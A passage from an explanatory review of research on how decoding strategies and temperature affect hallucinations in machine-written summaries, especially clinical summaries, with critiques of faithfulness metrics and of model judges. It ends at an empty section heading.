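If the doctor's summary mentions diabetes, only asthma still counts as an error, and the score falls to 1/5, or 20%. But the correction works only if the doctor wrote down the same inference, and it can also leave a real hallucination uncounted. If the doctor knew about the asthma from talking to the patient and included it as well, the adjusted score is zero, even though nothing in the model's input supported it.

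Both scores depend on the tagging software. If it doesn't recognise "DM2" in the notes as type 2 diabetes, a correct mention of diabetes in the summary counts as an error. Neither score can detect a contradiction between statements that use the same concepts, so a summary can score a perfect zero even if it says the doctors started lisinopril when they had stopped it. And because the scores are proportions, a longer summary can get a lower score with the same errors. With five more correct concepts, the first example's score would fall from 40% to 20%, even though the summary would still mention asthma.

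### Automatic faithfulness scores

Researchers developed most other faithfulness metrics for news articles, and each has weaknesses on clinical text.

**Entailment models** classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained on everyday sentences may fail to match "afebrile" with "without fever". It can also reject a sound inference drawn from two notes, because neither note implies it alone. Mehenni and Zouaq used such a model and warned that its scores may be unreliable because it had no medical training.

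**Question-answering scores** such as QuestEval generate questions from one text, answer them from the other and compare the answers. "HTN" and "hypertension" mean the same thing but share no words, so a correct answer can be marked wrong. Negation can also cause errors, since the program may list "fever" as a symptom when the text says "denies fever".

**Error classifiers** learn from examples. FactCC was trained partly on sentences that a program had corrupted, for instance by swapping a name or number or adding a "not", so it may miss other kinds of error, such as a real drug paired with the wrong reason for taking it. DAE checks the grammatical links between words, such as "stopped" and "lisinopril". It relies on grammar-parsing software to find these links, and Adams and colleagues found that software unreliable on hospital text. Neither classifier is likely to recognise an inference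 that requires medical knowledge.

**BARTScore** uses the encoder–decoder model BART to compute how probable the summary is, given the source. It is the average log probability of the summary's $n$ tokens:

$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1},\, x)$$

BARTScore is the average log-probability that a BART model assigns to the tokens of a summary. An unfamiliar abbreviation or a correct inference can lower the score, while a missing "not" may barely change it. BARTScore can also bias comparisons of decoding strategies. Beam search looks for text to which the summariser assigns high probability, so if the summariser is also a BART model, beam search will tend to get a better BARTScore whether or not its summaries are more accurate.

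**BERTScore** uses a language model's internal representations to match each word in one text with the most similar word in another. Wan and colleagues use it to compare a summary with its source and call the result BS-Fact. This method handles synonyms better, but it scores "fever" and "no fever" as very similar.

**Model judges** are large language models instructed to check a summary for factual errors. They can handle abbreviations, negation and inference better than the older scores, but Vachhani and colleagues found that their judgments depend heavily on the instructions.

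### How well the scores match clinicians' judgments

Adams and colleagues compared several automatic scores with the error rates the clinicians found in 245 sentences. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.54 for BARTScore, 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.45 for an entailment model. Even BARTScore accounted for less than a third of the variation in error rates. Entailment models were best at detecting wrong details, and all of the scores were poor at detecting missing ones.

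The scores worked much better when the researchers gave them only the relevant part of the record. Their average correlation was above 0.4 with one or two matching source sentences, but 0.09 with as much of the record as each score could process. However, a short extract can hide an error. If a summary quotes an old blood test, the number will match the source sentence, and only the rest of the record will show that it is out of date.

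In VeriFact, a system by Chung and colleagues, a model judges whether the patient's record supports each statement, using up to 50 facts from that record. In one of the best configurations, the model's agreement with the clinicians on short claims was 72% with five facts and 89% with 50. For whole sentences from machine-written summaries, the system's best agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 92.7%, while individual clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time.

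Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge may be better than the average clinician at checking facts. The comparison favours the judge, though, because a consensus removes some of the mistakes that make individual clinicians disagree. Also, most statements in these summaries were correct, so a judge could agree with the clinicians most of the time and still miss many errors. In one of the best configurations, the judge marked no machine-written sentences as absent from the record.

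Vasilev and colleagues' pilot study gives more reason for caution. Six open models summarised 30 patient records at temperature 0, and experts and two model judges assessed the 180 summaries. The experts found hallucinations in nine of the 30 summaries by one model, Qwen3-32B. Each judge caught only two of the nine. In another case, a summary gave a normal body temperature of 36.6 °C as 39.0 °C, a high fever, and a judge missed the error.

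Sometimes a judge penalized an error under the wrong criterion. One summary listed the patient's age as not specified, although the record gave it as 77, and the judge took points off for grammar. A study that used only the hallucination score would miss that error. The judge from the Qwen family also gave Qwen3-32B nearly perfect marks for relevance and structure, higher than the other judge's marks.

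Both judges were small models, with 14 and 24 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that model judges often agreed moderately to strongly with experts, although agreement varied widely by task. They also list known biases, including biases toward longer answers and toward text by related models. The bias toward longer answers could distort a comparison of decoding strategies that produce summaries of different lengths.

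### When the reference summary contains the error

ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, not whether the source supports it. Suppose a doctor's reference reads "Treated for pneumonia. See cardiology in two weeks", but the notes given to the model don't mention cardiology. A summary that reads only "Treated for pneumonia" is fully faithful to the notes but gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.55 out of 1. Adding "See cardiology in four weeks" raises the score to 0.88, although the notes don't support the appointment and the date doesn't match the reference.

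Many reference summaries contain facts that the source lacks. Wan and colleagues suggest this as one reason why ROUGE fell when their decoding methods made news summaries more faithful. In Vasilev and colleagues' study, the correlation between ROUGE and the experts' hallucination scores was only 0.10 to 0.19.

Training a model to imitate such references can have a similar effect. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), further training on clinician-written summaries nearly doubled the number of hallucinations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to 57.

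### Copying

Copying more of the source can also make a model's summaries more faithful, even if the model is no better at interpreting the text. Adams and colleagues found that the share of a sentence's words that also appear in the source correlated at 0.46 with the clinicians' error rates. This simple measure did about as well as the entailment model.

The more sophisticated scores may also partly measure copying. On the quarter of sentences with the least copying, the correlation for a BARTScore model trained on news fell from 0.54 to 0.30. Versions trained on hospital text did better on those sentences, at 0.42 and 0.43. This matters for current large language models because they tend to reword more than the older model in that study, which took 95% of the words in its summaries from the notes.

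A comparison of decoding strategies should therefore report copying alongside faithfulness, as Wan and colleagues did for some of their news summaries. If one strategy scores higher on faithfulness and also copies more, the improvement may come from the copying alone. Such an improvement may still be useful in a hospital, where accuracy matters more than rephrasing.

A summary can copy a note word for word and still be wrong. In a study by Adams and colleagues, one of the summaries that clinicians checked included "Rest - as per assessment", copied exactly from an earlier note. By the time of discharge the patient was gravely ill, and the advice was wrong.

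## Controlled comparisons on news, scientific and legal documents

Researchers isolate the effect of a decoding strategy by varying it while keeping the model and documents the same. Most have tested small models on news articles, but a few have used scientific papers, court documents or larger models.

### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling on news

When Wan and colleagues published their comparison in 2023, they knew of no earlier study of how decoding strategies affect faithfulness. They used BART to summarise about 11,000 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, with greedy decoding, beam search (width 10) and top-p sampling ($p = 0.9$). They checked every summary with the error classifier DAE, and crowd workers rated 200 summaries per strategy from each collection.

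| Strategy | CNN/Daily Mail: DAE error rate | CNN/Daily Mail: fully factual, by human rating | XSum: DAE error rate | XSum: fully factual, by human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8.15% | 92.5% | 65.35% | 45.0% |
| Beam search | 3.30% | 98.0% | 63.49% | 43.5% |
| Top-p sampling | 21.61% | 81.5% | 76.20% | 32.0% |

Raters were instructed to count unsupported details as errors. If a summary said a fire broke out at 2 a.m. and the article gave no time, that was a major error.

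Sampling did worst on both collections. On CNN/Daily Mail, beam search did best. The raters found no major errors in its 200 summaries, compared with 8 for greedy decoding and 16 for sampling. On XSum, the raters judged 87 beam search summaries and 90 greedy summaries fully factual, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The training data probably explains why beam search helped on only one collection. BART had learned from XSum to add details that are missing from the article, and a better search for probable text will not remove them. It learned to do this far less from CNN/Daily Mail.

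Compared with greedy decoding, sampling lowered the share of fully factual summaries by 11 percentage points on CNN/Daily Mail and 13 on XSum. The datasets differed much more. With greedy decoding, 55% of XSum summaries contained an error, compared with 7.5% on CNN/Daily Mail, a difference several times larger than any between the three decoding strategies.

Wan and colleagues also varied the beam width and the value of $p$. On CNN/Daily Mail, a beam width of 4 lowered the DAE error rate to 4.11%, achieving more than 80% of the improvement seen with a width of 10. For top-p sampling, the rate was 8.40% at $p = 0.3$, 10.05% at 0.5 and 12.64% at 0.7, so most of the increase came between 0.7 and 0.9. PEGASUS, a 568-million-parameter model designed for summarisation, showed the same pattern. Its DAE error rate on CNN/Daily Mail was 15.44% with greedy decoding, 8.23% with beam search and 28.53%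 with top-p sampling at 0.9.

The DAE error rates for BART on XSum look wrong because they stayed between 75% and 77% at every value of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9. At $p = 0.1$, top-p sampling keeps only the most probable token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%, so the rate should have been close to greedy decoding's 65%. PEGASUS behaved as expected, with 68.33% for both greedy decoding and $p = 0.1$. Perhaps the $p$ setting had no effect in the BART runs. If so, the 32.0% human rating for sampling on XSum may come from sampling with more randomness than intended.

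The automatic scores did not always agree, either. When PEGASUS summarised how-to articles from the website WikiHow, beam search lowered the DAE error rate from 75.34% to 60.21%, but greedy decoding scored slightly better on FactCC, another error classifier.

A decoding strategy could avoid errors by leaving out important facts, so Wan and colleagues also asked raters which summaries were the most and least informative. Sampling ranked last on both datasets. Beam search ranked above greedy decoding on CNN/Daily Mail and about level with it on XSum. The raters often disagreed, but their answers give no evidence that sampling made up for its errors by covering more of the article.

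Wider beams also contained candidates more faithful than the one beam search returned. Wan and colleagues therefore tested methods that choose among the candidates by faithfulness.

### Nine strategies on six collections

*Abstractive summarization through the prism of decoding strategies* (Frisoni, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader comparison of 3,532 runs, each applying one decoding strategy with one group of settings to one collection. Of these, 2,656 runs used encoder–decoder models of 406 to 447 million parameters, trained on the collection they summarized.

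| Collection | Documents | Average words in source | Average words in reference summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BBC news articles | 414 | 23 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | News articles | 754 | 58 |
| PubMed | Biomedical research papers | 3,096 | 207 |
| arXiv | Scientific papers | 5,771 | 161 |
| Multi-News | Groups of news articles | 1,948 | 248 |
| Multi-LexSum | Court documents from civil rights lawsuits | 88,123 | 127 |

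PubMed is the only medical collection. Its reference summaries are the papers' own abstracts, and it contains no patient records.

The strategies were greedy decoding, beam search, diverse beam search, contrastive search, plain sampling, top-k, top-p, eta sampling and beam sampling. Beam sampling keeps several partial texts, as beam search does, but draws their continuations at random. Frisoni and colleagues scored the results with ten automatic measures, including ROUGE, repetition and carbon footprint. They used one of the ten, BARTScore, to assess factuality. BART itself generated the summaries for two of the collections, so on those BARTScore may be higher for beam search for reasons other than accuracy.

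On PubMed, the choice of decoding strategy and settings changed ROUGE by up to 20 points. Diverse beam search had the best average across all the measures. Contrastive search had the highest ROUGE, followed by top-p sampling at $p = 0.8$ and beam sampling with a width of 3. These rankings are weak evidence about hallucination, because ROUGE measures overlap with the abstract.

On PubMed and arXiv, narrow beams gave better ROUGE scores, while wide beams allowed better BARTScores. Someone who tuned beam search for ROUGE, which measures word overlap, would therefore choose a narrow beam and might lose some faithfulness.

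### How to read the BARTScore gap

Frisoni and colleagues report that plain, top-k and top-p sampling had BARTScores about 41% worse on average, and conclude that these strategies are more prone to factual errors. They report that eta sampling and beam sampling did about 40% better and produced fewer hallucinations. These figures are averages over the six collections, not results for PubMed.

BARTScore is an average log probability, so it is negative, and a percentage difference between two negative scores has no clear meaning. A 40% gap in BARTScore therefore does not mean 40% more hallucinations. The paper also uses rescaled scores for some comparisons and does not state whether these percentages are based on the original or the rescaled values.

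The advantage of eta sampling is also questionable. At the study's settings, eta sampling discards only tokens with a probability of 0.4% or less, so it should behave much like plain sampling at temperature 1. Frisoni and colleagues ran plain, top-k and top-p sampling at temperatures of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, but did not vary the temperature for eta or beam sampling. At 0.8, top-k and top-p sampling produced clusters of very poor scores on five of the six collections, including PubMed. Those runs lowered the averages for top-k and top-p, and may explain much of eta sampling's advantage.

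The paper does not explain why a temperature of 0.8 did so badly. Lowering the temperature brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, which scored well, so the scores should have improved. There may have been a fault in the runs at 0.8.

Some of the summaries may have been barely readable. On CNN/Daily Mail, BARTScore varied by up to 9 points depending on the decoding strategy. If those scores are in their original natural-log units, a typical token in the worst summaries was about 8,000 times less probable than in the best. Garbled text would lower the average that far, but a wrong name or date would not.

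Frisoni and colleagues also tested an often overlooked setting, a ban on repeating any sequence of $n$ words, with $n$ from 2 to 5. Larger values make the ban less strict because long sequences repeat less often than short ones. In general, BARTScore improved and ROUGE fell as $n$ rose.

A strict ban on repeated $n$-grams could cause errors in a medical summary. With $n = 3$, a model that has already written "right lower lobe" must follow any later "right lower" with a different word, even if "lobe" has a probability of 99%.

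### Why the human comparison cannot rank all nine

Frisoni and colleagues also had three researchers compare pairs of summaries for 20 documents from each collection, without knowing which strategy had produced each summary. The researchers chose the better summary for coverage, precision, faithfulness and fluency. Top-p sampling did well on the two collections of short news articles, with a 75% preference. It did less well on longer documents, and beam search led on the collections that combine several documents.

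Different values of $p$ may explain why the news result seems to contradict Wan and colleagues, who found top-p sampling the least faithful strategy at $p = 0.9$. Frisoni and colleagues tested only 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their best ROUGE for top-p sampling on CNN/Daily Mail came at 0.4, where the method is close to greedy decoding. When Wan and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.5, the DAE error rate was at most 2 percentage points higher than with greedy decoding.

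For each collection, the judges saw summaries from only the three strategies with the best average of ROUGE, BERTScore and BARTScore. A strategy that produced few errors could easily have been excluded if its summaries were worded differently from the reference. The three strategies could also differ between collections, so high scores on XSum and PubMed may come from comparisons with different strategies.

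The selection also favoured strategies with many settings. Diverse beam search had 720 runs and greedy decoding only 16, which gave diverse beam search many more chances of a lucky high score. A full ranking would have required comparing 36 pairs per document instead of three, and choosing settings on separate documents.

Even among the three finalists, the differences were hard to judge. Agreement between judges averaged 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their preferences on fluency also conflicted with their preferences on the other qualities more than 66% of the time, so the more fluent summary was often not the more accurate one.

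### Larger models

Frisoni and colleagues used the remaining 876 runs to test two large language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the same six collections. Neither model had further training on these collections. They compared greedy decoding, plain sampling, top-k and top-p. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling consistently had the two highest average scores across ROUGE, BERTScore and BARTScore, and top-p was less sensitive to its settings than the other sampling methods.

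The best results most often came at a temperature of 0.8, the lowest of the three the study used for sampling. This fits the idea that less randomness helps, but it is the opposite of the unexpected result for the smaller models. Llama scored higher than Qwen throughout, though by less under greedy decoding than under sampling.

Frisoni and colleagues dropped beam search from these tests because it tended to return empty outputs, as it did in the 2019 study of machine translation. The encoder–decoder models avoided this problem because their outputs had a minimum length of 20 to 100 tokens, depending on the collection. A minimum length might also make beam search usable on large models, but forcing a model to continue when it would otherwise stop could cause hallucinations.

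The two large models had no clear advantage over BART in BARTScore, despite having almost 20 times as many parameters. This may be due to the score as much as to the models. Both models failed on the lawsuits under every decoding strategy, and some of their summaries were a single word.

Tests on newer models suggest that temperature matters less for them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources included news, scientific papers, Chinese fiction and European Union law. For 120 documents, the models wrote summaries at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and crowd workers judged them without knowing which were human. On faithfulness, the human summaries won 68% of comparisons at temperature 0 and 69% at both 0.3 and 0.7.

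Changing the prompt made more difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced their detailed prompt with a one-sentence request for a summary, the human summaries' win rate on faithfulness rose from 68% to 74%.

The workers compared each model summary with a human one, so the win rates are not error rates, and the study did not directly compare two temperatures. With 120 documents, it could also have missed a small effect. The result gives some reassurance about moderate temperatures such as 0.7, but none about high ones.

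Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found a much larger effect on one type of error, drawing conclusions broader than those in the source. They checked 4,900 summaries that ten models produced from scientific and medical papers. For example, one paper reported that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group, without mentioning the doses or the 26-week period.

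The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. A reduction of that size would, for example, lower a rate of 70% to about 36%. The summaries would then be more cautious than the original abstracts, 54% of which contained such a conclusion. That is possible, but the estimated reduction may also be too large. It is based on only 400 summaries at temperature 0 and comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the runs.

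The definition of a generalised conclusion is also broad. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" meets it, because the present tense implies that the finding holds beyond the people in the study. Many clinicians would not call that a hallucination. Turning a trial result into a treatment recommendation is more serious, but the 76% figure does not separate the two.

The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Peters and Chin-Yee studied older models than Liu and colleagues did and looked for a specific change in wording. A low temperature may keep a model's summaries closer to the source's wording without ordinary readers finding them noticeably more faithful.

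*An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) also favours a low temperature. It tested 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.1 gave the best ROUGE scores on every collection. The paper links this result to factual accuracy, which ROUGE does not measure.

Small differences might still matter if one generated text becomes the source for another. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a Llama model repeatedly translated 30 news documents from English to French and back. Factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady at a temperature close to zero, but it kept falling at temperature 1. The task was translation, but something similar could happen in a hospital if a model's discharge summary becomes part of the record that a model summarises at the patient's next admission.

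### From articles to patient records

Wan and colleagues found that heavy random sampling was harmful on both news collections and with both models. The harm should carry over to patient records, since sampling a wrong word can change a dose as well as a name. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because newer models may give one word so much of the probability that a moderate temperature rarely changes the choice.

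Beam search's advantage over greedy decoding is less likely to carry over to clinical text. Doctors' summaries, like XSum's, often contain facts missing from the source, so a small model trained on them will probably behave as BART did on XSum, where beam search made no real difference. These studies provide no usable comparison for large models that summarise on instruction, because the only attempt at beam search with such a model produced empty texts.

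Document length is another obstacle. In Liu and colleagues' tests on scientific papers, human summaries scored higher than the models' for faithfulness, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 for the longest third. The models all used greedy decoding, so randomness cannot explain the wider gap. Patient records can be longer still, and some of their notes may be out of date.

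Decoding strategy can make little difference when a source is too long for the model. The encoder–decoder model could take in only 4,096 tokens, less than 5% of the average lawsuit. BARTScores on the lawsuits had a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with at least 2.46 on every other collection. If a hospital's software cuts a record to fit, no decoding strategy can recover a diagnosis from the part that was cut.

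The human ratings would also need a different scale for clinical summaries. Wan and colleagues instructed raters to call an error minor if most readers would not notice it or would find it less important, and if a newspaper might not need to print a correction. In a clinical summary, the errors that readers do not notice can be the most dangerous. Few people would notice a wrong but plausible dose, and the next doctor might prescribe it.

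## Controlled comparisons on medical documents

Frisoni and colleagues dropped beam search from their tests of Llama 3.1 8B because it tended to return empty texts. Presacan and colleagues used beam search on an instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B and report no such problem. Beam search gave that model its highest ROUGE scores on summaries of medical articles. Their study, from August 2025, is the broadest comparison of decoding strategies on medical text so far.

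### Eleven strategies and five medical tasks

Presacan and colleagues tested their models on five tasks: translating medical text between German and English, summarising research articles, answering questions from students' flashcards, replying to health questions and writing captions for medical images. Each task had 100 samples. All the models were open, with at most 14 billion parameters. Four of them wrote summaries: Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma 4B, which is specialised for medicine.

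Two of the eleven strategies are new here. Typical sampling removes words that are too predictable as well as words that are too unlikely. DoLa compares the predictions of the model's last layer with those of an earlier layer and gives more weight to the last. For every strategy except greedy decoding, Presacan and colleagues tried several settings and kept the best. These are Llama's scores for summarisation:

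| Strategy | ROUGE |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.2374 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.2329 |
| Contrastive search | 0.2305 |
| Min-p | 0.2272 |
| DoLa | 0.2263 |
| Temperature (best of 0.3 to 0.9) | 0.2255 |
| Greedy | 0.2252 |
| Typical | 0.2223 |
| Top-p | 0.2217 |
| Eta | 0.2181 |
| Top-k | 0.2162 |

The differences are small. If a summary and its reference are both 200 words long and ROUGE counts single words, beam search and top-k sampling differ by about four matching words, and beam search and greedy decoding differ by two or three.

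The order of the table is roughly consistent with Frisoni and colleagues' PubMed results, in which contrastive search and diverse beam search also did well. But as in that study, strategies with many settings had an advantage because they had more chances at a high score (six for contrastive search, one for greedy decoding). Presacan and colleagues also introduced a bias in favor of greedy decoding, because they chose which models to include by how well they did with it.

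Across all five tasks, beam search scored significantly higher than eta, top-p and top-k sampling, and diverse beam search scored significantly higher than eta and top-k. Greedy decoding did not differ significantly from beam search or from any single kind of sampling. As a group, deterministic strategies scored higher than stochastic ones by a median of 0.0029 ROUGE. This difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than one word in a 200-word summary.

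No two strategies differed significantly within any one task. This is weak evidence that they perform alike, because the design could hardly have produced a significant result. The test measures how consistently one strategy beats another across models, and each text task had only four models. Even if two strategies were equally good, one would beat the other on all four models one time in eight, which is above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty.

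Min-p sampling had the best average rank for summarisation across the four models, although beam search did better on Llama. Presacan and colleagues suggest that min-p preserves key facts while allowing varied wording, but ROUGE scores are not enough to confirm this. A simpler explanation may be that min-p behaved much like greedy decoding, if its best setting was a high one. They tested base values up to 0.5, far above the usual 0.05 to 0.1. In the earlier five-token example, a base value of 0.5 would raise the cutoff to 0.275 and leave only "right".

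Beam search, diverse beam search and contrastive search were the slowest of the eleven decoding strategies, and top-p, top-k and typical sampling were the fastest.

### Medical models depend more on the decoding strategy

Presacan and colleagues also measured how much each model's ROUGE score varied across decoding strategies. Medical models' scores varied significantly more than those of general models, while model size had no significant effect on the variation. MedAlpaca 7B, for example, scored 0.4197 on the flashcard questions with beam search and 0.2972 with eta sampling. That gap is almost six times the gap between Llama's best and worst strategies for summarisation.

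They propose that further training on a narrow collection makes a model's probabilities less reliable. On questions outside that collection, the probabilities may also be flatter, which makes a random draw more likely to pick a poor word. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only five of the 18 combinations of model and task involved a medical model, and one of those was image captioning. MedAlpaca's large gap may also not be typical, since the flashcards come from a dataset published under the MedAlpaca name and the model may have been trained on them.

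Still, a hospital that replaces a general model with a medical one would be wise to retest its decoding settings. The medical models were more sensitive to those settings, and their output was not consistently better.

These results don't measure hallucination. The documents in the summarisation task were research articles from PubMed, the reference summaries were the articles' own abstracts, and nobody counted factual errors. Presacan and colleagues warn that a poor decoding strategy could lead to an unsafe dosage recommendation. They may well be right, but a wrong dose would barely change their scores. BERTScore, their other score for summaries, was even less sensitive than ROUGE. Across all tasks, it typically varied by about 0.2% between strategies, compared with 2.9% for ROUGE.

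### Temperature and overgeneralised conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee checked the claims in summaries for only one type of error, generalised conclusions. They estimated that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, an odds ratio of 0.24. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.50.

At a temperature of 0.7, with a plain request for a summary, GPT-4 Turbo drew a generalised conclusion in 50 of 100 summaries of medical abstracts. Only 20 of the abstracts did so. Applied to this result, an odds ratio of 0.24 would reduce the 50% to 19%, about the same rate as in the abstracts. The ends of the confidence interval would give 10% and 33%.

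The estimate may partly reflect differences between models, even though the comparison between temperatures of 0 and 0.7 includes only models accessed through an API. Peters and Chin-Yee ran other models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, on the companies' websites, where they could not set the temperature and its value is unknown, and they put those runs in a separate category.

Five models ran at temperature 0.7, but the 400 summaries at temperature 0 were enough for only two models to cover all 200 abstracts once. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which drew generalised conclusions in 76% to 93% of its summaries of medical abstracts, depending on the prompt. If Llama 3.3 was missing from the temperature 0 group, an analysis that pooled the models would wrongly attribute some of the difference between Llama 3.3 and the other models to temperature.

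Peters and Chin-Yee ran one regression that pooled the models and another that separated them. Temperature also had a significant effect in the second, so differences between models probably do not explain all of the effect. But the second regression let the effect of temperature vary by model, and in such an analysis a single figure for temperature normally describes only the baseline model. The paper does not specify which regression produced the 76%, and its tables contain no raw counts for temperature 0.

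There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the reduction applies to every model. With the plain prompt at a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.3 drew a generalised conclusion in 89% of summaries. Broad wording was presumably its most probable output for most abstracts, so a low temperature should help less than it would with a model that overgeneralises only occasionally.

Most of the changes were in tense and scope. GPT-4 Turbo summarized all 200 abstracts with the same prompt and temperature. In 41 summaries, it moved a result from the past to the present tense, and in 51 it turned a finding about particular participants into a statement about a whole category of people or things. It turned a finding into a recommendation, the change most likely to affect a patient's treatment, in only five. Even if temperature 0 removed all five, it would improve just 2.5% of the summaries.

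### Tasks with short answers

Researchers have also varied temperature on medical tasks that need only a short answer, and most found little effect. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the abstracts of 996 randomised trials and asked how many people each trial had randomised. They tested nine temperatures from 0 to 2.

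GPT-4o's usable answers were within 1% of the right number 94.1% of the time at temperature 0, 93.7% at 1.0 and 93.4% at 1.5. Obvious problems appeared only at the highest temperatures. At 2.0, GPT-4o returned a usable number for 89.2% of the abstracts, down from 98.7% at temperature 0. Both models were similarly stable when classifying 900 abstracts by whether they reported a randomised trial and whether they concerned cancer.

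Windisch and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier study of hospital records, in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70b also gave consistent results at temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0. The models predicted whether emergency patients would die in hospital and how long they would stay, and assigned diagnosis codes. Performance was still poor on diagnosis coding, where even GPT-4, the best model, found the complete code for at most 17% of the 1,283 patients.

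Hwangbo and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition*, used six models to correct transcripts of Korean nursing notes. Nurses had read the notes aloud, and the speech recognition software had often written English medical terms in Korean letters. The models had to restore the English. GPT-4.1 and the four Claude models each did about equally well at every temperature from 0 to 0.8. GPT-4o did slightly better with more randomness, with a character error rate of 16.1% at temperature 0 and 15.2% at 0.6.

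*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026) reports a much narrower test, in which diagnoses at temperatures of 0 and 0.1 agreed in 97.5% of 1,536 comparisons. But a model at 0.1 almost always picks the most likely token anyway, so this result doesn't show whether diagnoses would still agree at 0.7 or 1.0.

### Why long summaries may be different

A summary contains many facts, so a risk too small to notice in a single answer can add up. GPT-4o's drop from 94.1% to 93.7% in the trial abstracts is probably chance, especially as GPT-4o mini improved slightly over the same range. But suppose that a higher temperature really did add 0.4 percentage points of risk to every fact. In a summary with 60 facts, the chance of at least one additional error would be

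$$1 - 0.996^{60} \approx 0.21$$

About one summary in five would contain an error that it would not have had at the lower temperature. A study that collects one number per document would need many thousands of documents to detect the cause.

Short answers also leave little room for one bad word to affect later ones. Windisch and colleagues stopped the models after 10 tokens when asking for the number of participants. Some of the unusable answers contained the right information, usually at the beginning, before breaking down into fragments of several languages. One started with "849" and continued with nonsense. A program can easily detect such gibberish, but a wrong, fluent phrase in a summary of hundreds of tokens is harder to spot and can lead to further errors.

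The nursing notes were short too, averaging 32 tokens. The instructions from Oh and colleagues prohibited summarising and paraphrasing, so most of the correct output was already in the input. In an abstractive summary, the model must choose what to include and how to word it, so the decoding strategy can influence many more decisions.

Some errors cannot occur when the possible answers are fixed. For example, a model that must answer "true" or "false" cannot invent a cardiology appointment or omit a chest CT.

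Finally, a higher temperature can turn a patient's correct diagnosis into a wrong one without changing average accuracy, because the wrong first choices it avoids may offset the chance errors it adds.

### When the false detail is already in the text

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) varied temperature and counted hallucinations. They wrote 300 descriptions of imaginary patients, each with one fabricated detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. Physicians validated the cases. The researchers counted a hallucination when a model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

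According to the preprint *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks*, six models with standard settings hallucinated in 66% of outputs on average. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the rate to 44%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference.

This is expected if the error is the model's most probable output. Once a patient description mentions a blood test, the model is likely to go on to explain the result, whether or not the test exists.

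The task was not summarisation, though, and hallucination was defined differently. A summary that repeated the fabricated test would be faithful, since the source mentions it, and only the added explanation would be unsupported. The experiment is more relevant to patient records that already contain a mistake, perhaps one copied from an old note. A lower temperature probably won't stop a model from elaborating on that mistake.

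### The closest study on patient notes

No published study appears to have varied the decoding strategy on patient notes and had clinicians count the hallucinations under each. Hartman, Bapat and colleagues (2023) came closest in *A Method to Automate the Discharge Summary Hospital Course for Neurology Patients*. Using data from 6,600 admissions to the neurology unit of a New York hospital, they trained BART to summarise the notes and compared ordinary beam search with a constrained version, which bans a medical term unless the term or a synonym appears in the note.

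The researchers used the error classifier DAE to check two parts of the summaries, covering the patient's history before admission and the daily events in hospital. Their baseline was TextRank, a program that builds a summary by copying sentences from the source.

| Part of summary | Method | Words marked as errors | Sentences marked as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | TextRank | 0.3% | 0.7% |
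| History | Beam search | 6.3% | 42.4% |
| History | Constrained beam search | 5.7% | 40.6% |
| Daily events | TextRank | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| Daily events | Beam search | 9.9% | 28.8% |
| Daily events | Constrained beam search | 7.2% | 26.7% |

The constraint lowered every error rate, but only by about two percentage points for sentences. The figures for daily events are also hard to believe. The source should support nearly every sentence that TextRank copies from it, yet DAE marked 42.2% of them as errors. Hartman and colleagues used a version of DAE trained on XSum, a dataset of BBC news, and it may misjudge the abbreviations and fragments in a hospital's daily notes. If it marks copied sentences as errors that often, a two-point difference is weak evidence that one decoding strategy is more accurate than another.

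In the study, an internist and a neurologist each rated 25 automated summaries and 25 written by physicians, without knowing which were which. For factual accuracy, the automated summaries averaged 6.4 out of 10 and the physicians' summaries 8.6. The raters did not compare constrained with ordinary beam search, so their ratings do not show whether the constraint made a difference that a doctor could notice.

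The model still sometimes named the wrong surgeon or swapped the dates of two procedures. Hartman and colleagues explain that it had filled in the most common name or date. The constraint could not prevent this because it applied only to medical terms.

### What a direct experiment would need

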